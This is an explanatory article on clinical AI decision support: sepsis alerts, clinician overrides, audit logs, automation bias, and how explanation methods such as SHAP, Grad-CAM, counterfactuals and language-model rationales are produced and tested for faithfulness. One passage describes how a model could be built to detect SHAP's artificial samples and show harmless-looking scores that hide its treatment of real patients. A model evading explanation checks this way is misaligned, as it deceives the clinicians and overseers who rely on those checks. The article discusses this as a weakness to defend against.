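# Explanations, audit logs and clinician overrides in clinical AI decision support

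## Background: advice, response, explanation and record

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as an alert, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a proposed treatment. The clinician may follow the advice, change it or reject it, and a rejection is called an override. Many systems also show an explanation beside the advice, which is information meant to convey why the model produced it. Many keep an audit log, a time-stamped record for reconstructing what the software put out and how the clinician responded. How much an explanation or a log can prove about a system's safety depends on where it is produced in the sequence from the patient's data to the patient's outcome.

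### Three kinds of decision support

The oldest kind of decision support applies fixed rules. *Evaluation of a Sepsis Alert System at a Veterans Affairs Medical Center* (Roberts, Akbar and colleagues, 2024) examined an alert for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software counted SIRS criteria, which are abnormal findings in temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells, and raised an alert when a patient outside intensive care met enough of them within 24 hours. Anybody with the chart can redo the count by hand, so the alert needs no separate explanation.

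A predictive model uses a formula learnt from past patients. Epic, whose record software many American hospitals use, sells a sepsis model that adds up the results of many small decision trees to give every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic put the model's use at 731 hospitals in August 2025. A competing system from Johns Hopkins University won clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration in May 2026 (HealthDay, *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors*, 2026). Nobody can redo these models' calculations at the bedside, which raises the question of how to explain their results.

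Language models are the newest kind of decision support, and they answer in prose. At 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians could press a button named AI Consult, which sent the de-identified notes of the visit to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, missing tests and treatment. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used AI Consult in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations over three months in 2024. One answer can contain half a dozen recommendations with reasons mixed in, which makes it harder to tell what the clinician accepted.

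### One sepsis alert, from data to outcome

In December 2022, the University of California San Diego switched on COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the path of an alert in detail.

The software collects the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications every hour. The model uses these data to compute a risk score for sepsis beginning within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from the training cases, the model marks the patient as indeterminate. The designers added this step to reduce false alarms.

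A score produces an alert only when it exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. The San Diego team set theirs so that the model would detect 80% of septic patients. Earlier work had found that about one alert in five was correct at that setting, so the team knowingly accepted the false alarms. A higher threshold would have produced fewer of them but missed more sepsis.

The software then writes the score and the features that contributed most to it into the patient's electronic record as the first log entry. When a nurse next opens the chart, an alert shows the model's "top reasons", which serve as the explanation. This may happen some time after the model computed the score, so a log that holds only the time of the score cannot establish when a person first saw it.

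The nurse can click one of three buttons: "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment or workup in progress", or "will notify the physician immediately". The system records the click as the second log entry, or stores "no acknowledgement" if the nurse leaves the chart without choosing. Clicking "no infection suspected" mutes the alert for that patient for 8 hours, and clicking either of the others mutes it for 12 hours. The departments saw about 235 alerts a month. Nurses chose to notify the physician in roughly 55% of cases and left without choosing in 5.9%.

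The outcome comes last, and the alert system does not produce it, so Boussina and colleagues had to extract it from hospital records afterwards. Among patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model projected from the period before the launch. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the study had no group of patients treated at the same time without the alert, and only one of the two hospitals showed a significant drop. The team also did not assess the alert's effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, who on the earlier figures account for about four in five alerts.

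### Acceptance, modification and override

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to reviewer, who accepts, rejects or revises the software's recommendations. Acceptance means carrying out the recommendation as given. Modification means keeping part of it and changing the rest, for example by prescribing the suggested drug at another dose. An override is a decision to reject the recommendation or act against it, whether or not the clinician registers that decision in the software.

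Alert buttons match these definitions only loosely. "Will notify the physician" looks like acceptance, but the physician may examine the patient and decide against treatment. A clinician who chooses "Treatment in progress" agrees with an alert that came too late to change anything. A nurse who closes the window without choosing may have dismissed the alert or be on the way to the bedside.

AI Consult had no response button, so a panel of physicians compared the clinician's notes from before and after the advice. Agweyu and colleagues found no change they could attribute to the model in 917 of 1,469 visits, minor changes in 358 and major changes in 194. Some of the advice in the 917 visits will have confirmed what the clinician already planned, so those visits can't all be counted as overrides.

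### Right or wrong, followed or not

Advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow it or not. That gives four results.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice was right** | Correct acceptance | Wrong override (under-reliance) |
| **Advice was wrong** | Wrong acceptance (over-reliance) | Correct override |

The patient gets the right decision only when the clinician correctly accepts or correctly overrides the software's advice. A wrong acceptance lets the software's error reach the patient, and a wrong override discards correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) accordingly treats appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Following the advice more often, or less often, is not in itself an improvement.

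An override rate is a poor measure of how well clinicians judge alerts. Suppose a nurse sees 100 sepsis alerts, of which 20 are correct, and overrides 80. If those are the 80 false alarms, the nurse has made no mistakes. But a nurse who picked 20 alerts at random to act on would also override 80, and would on average dismiss 16 of the 20 patients who had sepsis. The log would show the same override rate for both nurses, which is one reason to be careful when interpreting the high override rates for medication alerts.

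The Kenyan study reports counts for the two bad results. The physicians judged that 115 of the 1,469 answers contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 in part, and did not act on the other 48. In 362 visits, the model gave helpful guidance about a risk in the clinician's plan, but the clinician went ahead with the plan anyway. Agweyu and colleagues calculated that clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the beneficial advice. Follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm.

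The 58% probably overstates how much the model misled people. The team reviewed the cases rated most severe and found that many were judgement calls and most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. In such a case, the clinician did not change their mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) avoids this problem by counting over-reliance only when the user's first decision was correct, the advice was wrong and the user switched. This requires recording the first decision before the advice appears, and a sepsis alert that pops up when the chart opens does not collect that decision.

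### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, is a well-known cause of wrong acceptance. AHRQ notes that time pressure and heavy workload make it worse. These same conditions lead hospitals to buy such tools. AHRQ distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. Complacency can grow as the software gets better.

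*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the size of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but the experimenters made 12 of the next 40 wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because no real AI produced the suggestions and the experimenters chose the error rate, these figures show that the effect can be large, but not how large it is in everyday practice.

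Asking clinicians whether they trust the system does not reliably show whether they will follow its advice either. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) describes a small experiment, mostly with nurses, in which participants reported lower trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on the AI. The studies differed in both profession and task, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

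Automation bias can also occur when the system gives no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. Override logs don't capture errors of omission, because without an alert there is no response to log. Missing alerts can be common. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports on a study at eight New York emergency departments in which Epic's model for children found only about a third of 189 sepsis cases.

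### What makes advice right

All of this presupposes that somebody knows which advice was correct. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 30 have sepsis.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the system flags: if 24 of the 30 get an alert, it is 80%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are correct: if the system raised 120 alerts to catch those 24 patients, it is 20%.
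- **Calibration** is the match between predicted and observed risk: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have sepsis.
- **The reference standard** is the best available judgement of the right answer, such as an expert panel, a test result or a later outcome: if a stricter panel accepts only 18 of the 24 as sepsis, the positive predictive value drops to 15% although the model has not changed.

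Vendors often quote another number, the area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model can rank patients well and still give many false alerts. *AI Monitoring*, a post by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a hospital readmission model that met the usual standard on this measure but was wrong most of the times it flagged a patient.

A sepsis model's measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis used as the reference standard. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's current adult model on 198,494 hospital visits in silent mode, with the scores hidden from clinicians, and checked it against three accepted definitions. The positive predictive value was 11.4%, 6.8% and 5.9%. They also caution that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, though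 a clinician might easily assume so because the scale runs from 0 to 100. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory. Across the four health systems they studied, between 13% and 26% of alerts at these system-specific thresholds were correct.

The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used also introduces a circularity, because it counts patients as septic only if clinicians ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. It misses septic patients whom nobody treated. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, that order helps make the alert correct, so the reference standard partly depends on the clinician's response that it should be used to judge.

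### Documentation, explanation and record

People use the word transparency for three different things, and evidence of one can easily pass for evidence of another.

Documentation describes the model in general and contains nothing about individual patients. Its usual forms are the model card, which sets out a model's design, test results, intended use and known limits, and the data sheet, which does the same for the data. An overseer can use these to check whether a hospital is using a sepsis model on the kind of patient its makers tested it on.

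An explanation concerns a single output. If an alert lists a high heart rate and a raised lactate, an overseer can check whether both values are in the chart and whether they make clinical sense as signs of sepsis. A plausible list does not prove that those values drove the score.

A record describes an event, including which version of the model ran, what data it used, what it produced, who saw the output and what they did. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard format for recording each model run and adding outcomes later if they become available. If the record includes the explanation, it can establish that the software generated a given list of reasons, but not that the list accurately describes how the model produced its output.

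Records can also show patterns that are not visible in any single case. Noori and colleagues logged an early-warning model in an intensive care unit in Bern, where staff had complained of frequent alarms just after admission. The log supported the complaint, with 16.5% of all alarms falling in the first hour, at similar rates in patients who later deteriorated and those who stayed stable. The unit stopped sending first-hour alarms to physicians. The log also revealed a fault that bedside staff had not noticed. The predicted risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test increased from under 2 hours to over 22, even in patients who were within eight hours of deteriorating.

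## How explanations of an AI output are produced

A sepsis alert used in San Diego shows nurses the model's "top reasons" when they open a chart. A neural network does not produce reasons as it computes a score, so designers have to add a second calculation to generate them. One method calculates how many points an input, such as a high lactate, added to the score. Another identifies a change in the inputs that would have prevented the alert, and a third finds earlier patients who resembled this one. A clinician who confuses one type of explanation with another can draw a wrong conclusion even when the explanation is accurate.

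### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a share of the score for one patient. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, each input's share is its value for that patient times its weight. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing the score among them.

The most popular rule comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's fair share is the extra profit they bring, averaged over all the groups of colleagues they might join. With features as the employees and the model's output as the profit, the share of feature *i* is its Shapley value:

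$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features that excludes *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when it has only the features in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in output from adding *i* to *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

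A model might predict the risk of sepsis from two inputs, heart rate and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. It predicts a 10% risk when both are normal, 30% when only lactate is high, 20% when only heart rate is high, and 50% when both are high. For a patient with both, the explanation averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added.

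| Which feature enters first | Points for lactate | Points for heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 30 − 10 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Heart rate | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| **Average** | **25** | **15** |

The credits for lactate and heart rate add up to 40 points, the full increase from 10% to 50%. Alone, lactate would have added 20 points and heart rate 10. The remaining 10 points arise only when both findings are present, and the method splits them equally. A clinician who reads "lactate +25" cannot tell that 5 of those points depend on the heart rate.

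Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built this rule into a method called SHAP. They proved that it is the only additive way to divide the score that meets three conditions: the contributions sum to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls if the model changes so that the feature has more effect. Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of features grows, since two features need four runs of the model and thirty need more than a billion. Software therefore estimates the values, and Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms for doing so.

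It is harder to define what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models can't run with a missing value, such as lactate, so the software fills in a substitute, and the choice of substitute changes the explanation. The example above compares the patient with somebody whose lactate and heart rate are both normal. If the hospital instead compares the patient with somebody whose heart rate is already high, the starting risk is 20%, lactate gets 30 points and heart rate gets none, although the patient, the model and the final score of 50% are the same. A reference group split evenly between the two kinds of people gives lactate 27.5 points and heart rate 7.5.

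Explanations of published sepsis models usually start from an average over many patients. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* uses the model's mean output over a sample of its training data, so the contribution assigned to each input describes how a patient differs from other patients in intensive care. A moderately raised lactate might have a small contribution with this baseline but a large one if the baseline came from patients in a general clinic.

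The software can also draw substitutes with or without regard to the patient's other values. If it disregards them, it will test some combinations that no real patient has, but a feature that the model never uses gets no credit. If it draws only substitutes that fit the other values, the combinations are realistic, but related features share the credit. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input. The second approach still gave body mass index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

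None of these numbers identifies a cause of illness. Chen and colleagues explain that the calculation intervenes on the model's input values, not on the real-world things they represent. For example, if a sepsis model takes "blood culture ordered" as an input, that input would probably have a large contribution because doctors order cultures when they suspect infection, but cancelling the order would not make the patient safer. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* includes the same warning about its SHAP results.

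How much of this the clinician sees varies. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* describes an intensive-care patient with a predicted mortality of 0.84 and attributes 0.31 of it to the ratio of two blood proteins that change with inflammation. The developers of COMPOSER, the San Diego model, had heat maps of the 15 variables that contributed most over the 12 hours before sepsis began. The nurse gets the risk score and the top features, according to the commentary *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*. A short list of this kind leaves out the starting point and anything that lowered the score. If it also leaves out the numbers, the nurse cannot tell how much each feature added.

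### Heat maps on images

An X-ray has far too many pixels for a list of contributions, so image software usually colours the regions that mattered. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give a method for convolutional networks, which search an image for visual patterns layer by layer. For a network that looks for pneumonia, it works like this:

1. The network processes the X-ray. Its last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, each of which records where one visual pattern appears. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grids have 14 by 14 cells.
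2. The software takes the score for pneumonia and computes its gradient, which is how much the score would rise if the value in each cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over each grid, which gives every pattern a single weight.
4. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together cell by cell.
5. It sets negative totals to zero.
6. It stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

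Steps 4 and 5 in symbols are

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

where *A^k* is the grid for pattern *k*, *α_k* is its weight, and ReLU is the operation that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose one pattern has a weight of 0.5 and another has −0.4. A cell where their values are 3 and 2 comes to 0.7, so it gets some colour. A cell with 1 and 2 comes to −0.3 and stays blank. The radiologist therefore can't distinguish a region that counted against pneumonia from one that had no effect.

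The map is also coarse. On an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each of the 14 cells across the map covers 2.5 centimetres of the image's width. The smooth edge of a coloured patch comes from stretching the map in the last step and does not trace the edge of anything in the lung.

A heat map shows which parts of an image a network relied on, but not what it detected there. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a picture of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to avoid this problem, and in their example the map for "cat" highlights only the cat. A radiologist could check for the problem by also requesting the map for a competing diagnosis, if the product offers one. Location alone can still reveal that a network relied on something irrelevant.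 Rudin describes a network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which reflects the equipment and not the patient's lungs. If the map highlighted that word, the radiologist would have good reason to distrust the result.

### What would have changed the output

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes how to search for the smallest one. The software leaves the model as it is and looks for an altered patient record *x′* that minimises

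$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term is large when the score of the altered record, *f(x′)*, is far from the target *y′*, which could be a score just below the alert threshold. The second term is the distance between the altered record and the real patient, *x*. The software raises *λ* until the score comes close enough to the target. To measure the distance, it divides each change by how much that variable normally varies between people and adds up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two values.

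In the two-input example, suppose the alert fires at a risk of 25%. With a normal lactate the risk would have been 20%, and with a normal heart rate it would have been 30%. The clinician would read that the alert would not have fired if the lactate had been normal. If the threshold were 35%, either change alone would have prevented the alert, and the software would have to show both or pick one. Heart rate would get 15 points of Shapley credit at either threshold, because that calculation does not use the threshold.

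The 2017 paper tests the method on a small neural network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. One woman would have had a score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into the test had been 154.3, while another would have needed different glucose and insulin values to reach that score. Clinicians could use such statements to catch errors in the data. For example, if an alert depends on a single lactate result, they have reason to check whether somebody mishandled the sample.

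The search for a counterfactual can also return impossible values. In the paper's test on law students' marks, a cruder measure of distance produced a grade average of −1.6, and a clinical version might propose a blood pressure that no living patient has. Images are harder still, because a change too small to see can flip the result. A counterfactual is also not treatment advice, because the method changes each value as if it were independent of the others, whereas a drug that lowers lactate will alter much else. A variable that does not appear in the counterfactual may still have mattered, since there are usually other changes that would have altered the output.

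### Similar past cases

Case-based software compares a patient with similar past patients, much as clinicians often reason from patients they remember. It represents each patient as a list of numbers, measures the distance to past patients and retrieves the nearest. The clinician might see five earlier patients, four of whom turned out to have sepsis, and could open their records to judge whether the resemblance is relevant. The usefulness of the match depends largely on what the distance takes into account, because two patients can have nearly identical blood results but differ in the one respect that matters, such as an operation the day before.

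Rudin includes case-based reasoning among the designs that people can interpret directly, which applies when the comparison with earlier cases produces the prediction. If a neural network computes the score and a separate search then finds similar patients, their cases are useful background, but the network may have relied on something quite different.

### Models simple enough to read

Some models, like the Veterans Affairs sepsis alert, need no separate explanation. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* describes a similar alert at Penn State Hershey Medical Center that also lists the criteria the patient met. People wrote rules like these by hand for decades. MYCIN, an early program for identifying infections, had a rule that a round, gram-negative organism is strong evidence for *Neisseria*.

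Rudin argues that machine learning can produce short rule-based models. The computer searches for the model with the lowest total of error rate plus a penalty for length. If the penalty is 0.01 per rule, it adds a rule only if that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. In her main example, which comes from criminal justice, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest on data from one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

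She prefers readable models for two reasons. First, an explanation that matched a complicated model for every patient would be an equivalent model, so nobody would need the complicated one. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some patients, and the clinician does not know which. Second, a readable model shows what it leaves out. A doctor who can see that a score ignores recent surgery knows to allow for it, but with a black box they may not know that surgery is missing.

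The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee say that the best results on large datasets often come from complex models, and Selvaraju and colleagues describe classical rule-based systems as easy to interpret but not very accurate. Rudin answers that the difference is often negligible when the data are structured and meaningful, as laboratory results are. In her work predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more by interpreting the models and correcting the data. She accepts that good simple models take more computing and expert time to build.

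The evidence on sepsis does not settle whether a short model can perform as well as a neural network. Boussina and colleagues note that older alerts based on clinical criteria gave many false alarms and did not improve patients' outcomes. But people wrote those rules by hand, so their results do not test Rudin's proposal. A fair test would train a neural network and the best possible short model on the same patients.

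A newer San Diego system combines the two approaches. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a language model to COMPOSER for patients whose scores fell in an uncertain range, from 0.5 to 0.75. The language model reads the clinical notes and answers yes-or-no questions about signs such as fever or low blood pressure. A conventional probability calculation, which a clinician could follow on paper, then ranks sepsis against 18 conditions that can look like it. This version detected 72.1% of septic patients, and 52.9% of its alerts were correct. When the team instead asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis, the figures were 34.4% and 35.1%.

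The 52.9% is probably too high, because the team counted an alert as true if sepsis was among the top five diagnoses for a septic patient, but as false only if sepsis ranked first for a patient without it. Even so, a readable final step did not seem to reduce this system's accuracy. The step before it, in which the language model interprets the notes, is still just as opaque.

### Rationales, reasoning and sources from language models

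A language model can produce a written rationale, a visible chain of reasoning or a set of cited sources to explain its output. A reader can check different things in each, although they may look alike on the screen.

A written rationale states reasons alongside the answer, as in the advice given at the Nairobi clinics. The San Diego system prompts its language model for a "Yes or No" on each sign and then a "concise justification". If the model follows that order, it writes the justification after the answer, so the justification cannot have influenced the answer. As with a list of features, a reader can check the justification against the chart, but a match does not prove that the stated reasons led to the "Yes". Shashikumar and colleagues ran the system in silent mode, so their study does not show how nurses would use these justifications.

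In a visible chain of reasoning, the intermediate steps come before the answer. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what precedes it, so the steps can affect the conclusion. A clinician can check the reasoning, for example whether the patient's kidney function has halved, whether the dose calculation is correct and whether the conclusion follows. A mistake in any of these is a good reason to recheck the advice. If every step is sound, the clinician has a valid argument for the recommendation, but researchers need separate tests to find out whether the model relied on that argument.

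AI systems usually produce cited sources through retrieval-augmented generation. The software cuts a collection of documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the language model, which writes an answer with references. The reader can then check whether each reference exists, supports the sentence, is up to date and applies to the kind of patient in question. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions in this way. Physicians in that evaluation found its recommendations clear, relevant and well supported, but favourable ratings do not establish that each reference supports the sentence it is attached to.

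Alu and Oluwadare distinguish systems that attach references to a finished answer from systems that build the answer out of retrieved passages. In the first design, the model may make a claim from its training and then find a reputable paper to cite for it. They recommend the second design, along with a log of the retrieved passages, but they have not built a prototype. Guaranteeing that an answer comes only from the retrieved passages would be difficult, because a language model can still draw on what it learnt in training.

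The reader also can't see what the search missed. For each sign, the San Diego system gives its language model only the five passages from the patient's notes that best match the question. In a long record, a sentence that rules out sepsis could be in a passage the model doesn't receive.

### Displayed confidence

Some software shows a confidence score with its answer. The score does not explain the answer, but it can help a clinician decide how carefully to check it, provided the score is calibrated, meaning that predicted risk matches observed risk.

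A hospital has to check a model's calibration in each group where clinicians will use its predictions, because a model that is calibrated on average can be badly wrong for each one. Suppose a model gives a 50% risk of sepsis to 100 patients in the emergency department and 100 on the wards, and sepsis develops in 70 of the first group and 30 of the second. Half of the 200 patients develop sepsis, so the model looks perfectly calibrated overall, but its estimate is 20 percentage points too low in the emergency department and 20 points too high on the wards. The hospital also has to repeat the check as patients and treatments change.

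The San Diego scores, like Epic's, are not percentages of risk. Shashikumar and colleagues found that the share of correct alerts was low and nearly constant for scores between 0.5 and 0.75, so a patient who scored 0.74 was hardly more likely to have sepsis than one who scored 0.52.

Probabilities from a readable calculation can also mislead. The San Diego calculation multiplies the evidence from each sign as if the signs were independent. Suppose the risk of sepsis is 20%, and fever and raised inflammatory markers are each three times as common in patients with sepsis as in patients without it. Fever raises the risk to 43%, and the second sign raises it to 69%. But if the two signs always occurred together, the second would add no information, and the risk would stay at 43%. The team used the results only to rank diagnoses, and this error affects rankings less than it affects percentages.

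A model can also indicate uncertainty by withholding a prediction, as COMPOSER does when it marks an unfamiliar patient as indeterminate. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* compares COMPOSER with an ordinary neural network in a second hospital's emergency department. COMPOSER produced 78% fewer false alarms per patient-hour, but the share of alerts that were correct was almost the same, at 13.4% against 13.0%. Nurses would have had far fewer interruptions but little reason to trust each alert more.

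A language model's answer can include a statement of confidence, such as "very likely" or "90% certain". These statements are generated text like the rest of the answer, and they mean little until somebody has checked how often answers labelled "90% certain" are correct. Agreement between repeated runs is a different measure. The San Diego system runs each question three times and takes the majority answer, which filters out random variation. But if the model misreads a note the same way every time, the three answers will agree and still be wrong.

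## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a clinician, and faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output. An explanation that attributes a sepsis alert to a high lactate may convince a nurse even if the model scored the patient mainly on a doctor's order for a blood culture.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful because it is calculated separately from the model's score, and that calculation can be wrong even when the score is right. A radiologist looking for pneumonia may well accept a heat map that covers the lungs, even if the network relied on something else. A language model has learnt from medical writing what a good justification looks like, so it can generate one regardless of how it reached its answer.

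Researchers change the model or its input and check whether the explanation changes as it should, because nobody has a set of correct explanations to compare it with. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) acknowledges this lack for heat maps. Researchers can run these tests without clinicians.

### Randomising the model

A neural network's weights hold everything it has learnt, so replacing them with random numbers leaves it only able to guess. A heat map that depends on what the network learnt should then change completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They randomised the weights block by block, from the output back towards the input, and compared each new map with the original.

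The plain gradient maps and the Grad-CAM maps both changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced the same map even after everything the network had learnt had been erased. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, failed in the same way.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. They give a medical parallel. If somebody randomly assigned diagnoses to CT scans and the explanation stayed the same, it could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

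The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any trained model. A radiologist might find a crisp outline of an organ persuasive. With another method, integrated gradients, a bird was still visible in the map after the team had randomised several blocks. Anyone who looked only at the shape would have missed that the areas marked as counting for or against the prediction no longer matched the original map.

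Later work made these results harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. It trained networks to identify one object in pictures of two, then checked whether the maps highlighted the object that determined the answer. Guided backpropagation passed this version. It may have done poorly on the original test because, in a photograph of a single bird, the maps from a trained network and a random one have little to outline except the bird. Grad-CAM's pass was not clear-cut either, because on one measure of visual similarity its maps stayed as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

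The test can still expose serious faults. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* applied it to LeGrad, a newer method. Randomising the last block of the network changed the classification of between a third and two thirds of the images, yet the correlation between LeGrad's new maps and the originals stayed above 0.93. A vet would have seen almost the same map beside a different diagnosis. According to the study, passing such a check is "a weak guarantee", because a map can depend on the trained model and still miss the lesion.

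### Deleting the features named as important

If an explanation correctly ranks the inputs behind a score, removing the top one should change the score more than removing any other. In the two-input sepsis model described earlier, resetting lactate to normal lowers the predicted risk more than resetting heart rate does, so an explanation that put heart rate first would fail this test.

A faithful explanation can also fail this test. For example, a model might give a risk of 50% if lactate, blood pressure or both are abnormal, and 10% otherwise. If both are abnormal, resetting either one leaves the risk at 50%, as if neither mattered. A Shapley calculation gives each 20 percentage points, which is a fair description of the model. The tester would have to reset both together to see their effect, and with dozens of related laboratory values, nobody can try every combination.

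Tests on images also require a choice of what to put in place of the missing pixels. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that a method ranked highest and measured how the network's prediction score recovered as more of the image returned. A higher result means the method found useful regions sooner. The best method, guided integrated gradients, scored 0.735, compared with 0.683 for regions chosen at random and only 0.594 for Grad-CAM.

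Taken literally, the result means that Grad-CAM was worse than chance at finding what the network used. But it may instead have scored worse because it leaves one patch of an otherwise missing image, which resembles nothing in the training data, while a random choice leaves a thin sample of the whole chest. The researchers advise caution because the results conflicted with their visual assessment and with a second measure. The visual assessment should count for little, since the test is meant to avoid judging maps by their looks. But if two measures rank the same maps differently, a hospital can't rely on whichever one a vendor chooses.

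### Near-identical inputs and competing methods

A faithful explanation should also be reasonably stable. If a patient's lactate is 4.1 instead of 4.0 and the score barely moves, the top reason should not switch from lactate to heart rate. Adebayo and colleagues cite two research groups that manipulated heat maps in unintended ways. But an explanation can easily be stable without being faithful. An edge detector gives nearly the same output for nearly the same image, and its output contains no information about the model.

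SHAP has a related weakness when the software creates artificial patients with unrealistic combinations of values. A developer could build a model that detects these patients and gives them harmless-looking scores, so that the explanation hides how the model treats real patients. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that SHAP is open to attack and repeat the recommendation to keep unrealistic samples out of the calculation.

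Agreement between two explanation methods on the same output may be only weak evidence that either explanation is faithful to the model. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain conditions, versions of two popular methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, give the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. Under those conditions, the methods would agree whether or not their explanations were faithful.

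Two explanation methods can also disagree when both are correct. For example, lactate's share of a sepsis score depends on which patients the software uses for comparison. A disagreement suggests an error only if the methods were supposed to measure the same thing against the same comparison group. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) proposes combining several explanations to reduce the number of misleading ones. This should help when the methods go wrong in different ways, but not when they share a fault, such as tracing the edges in an image.

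### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

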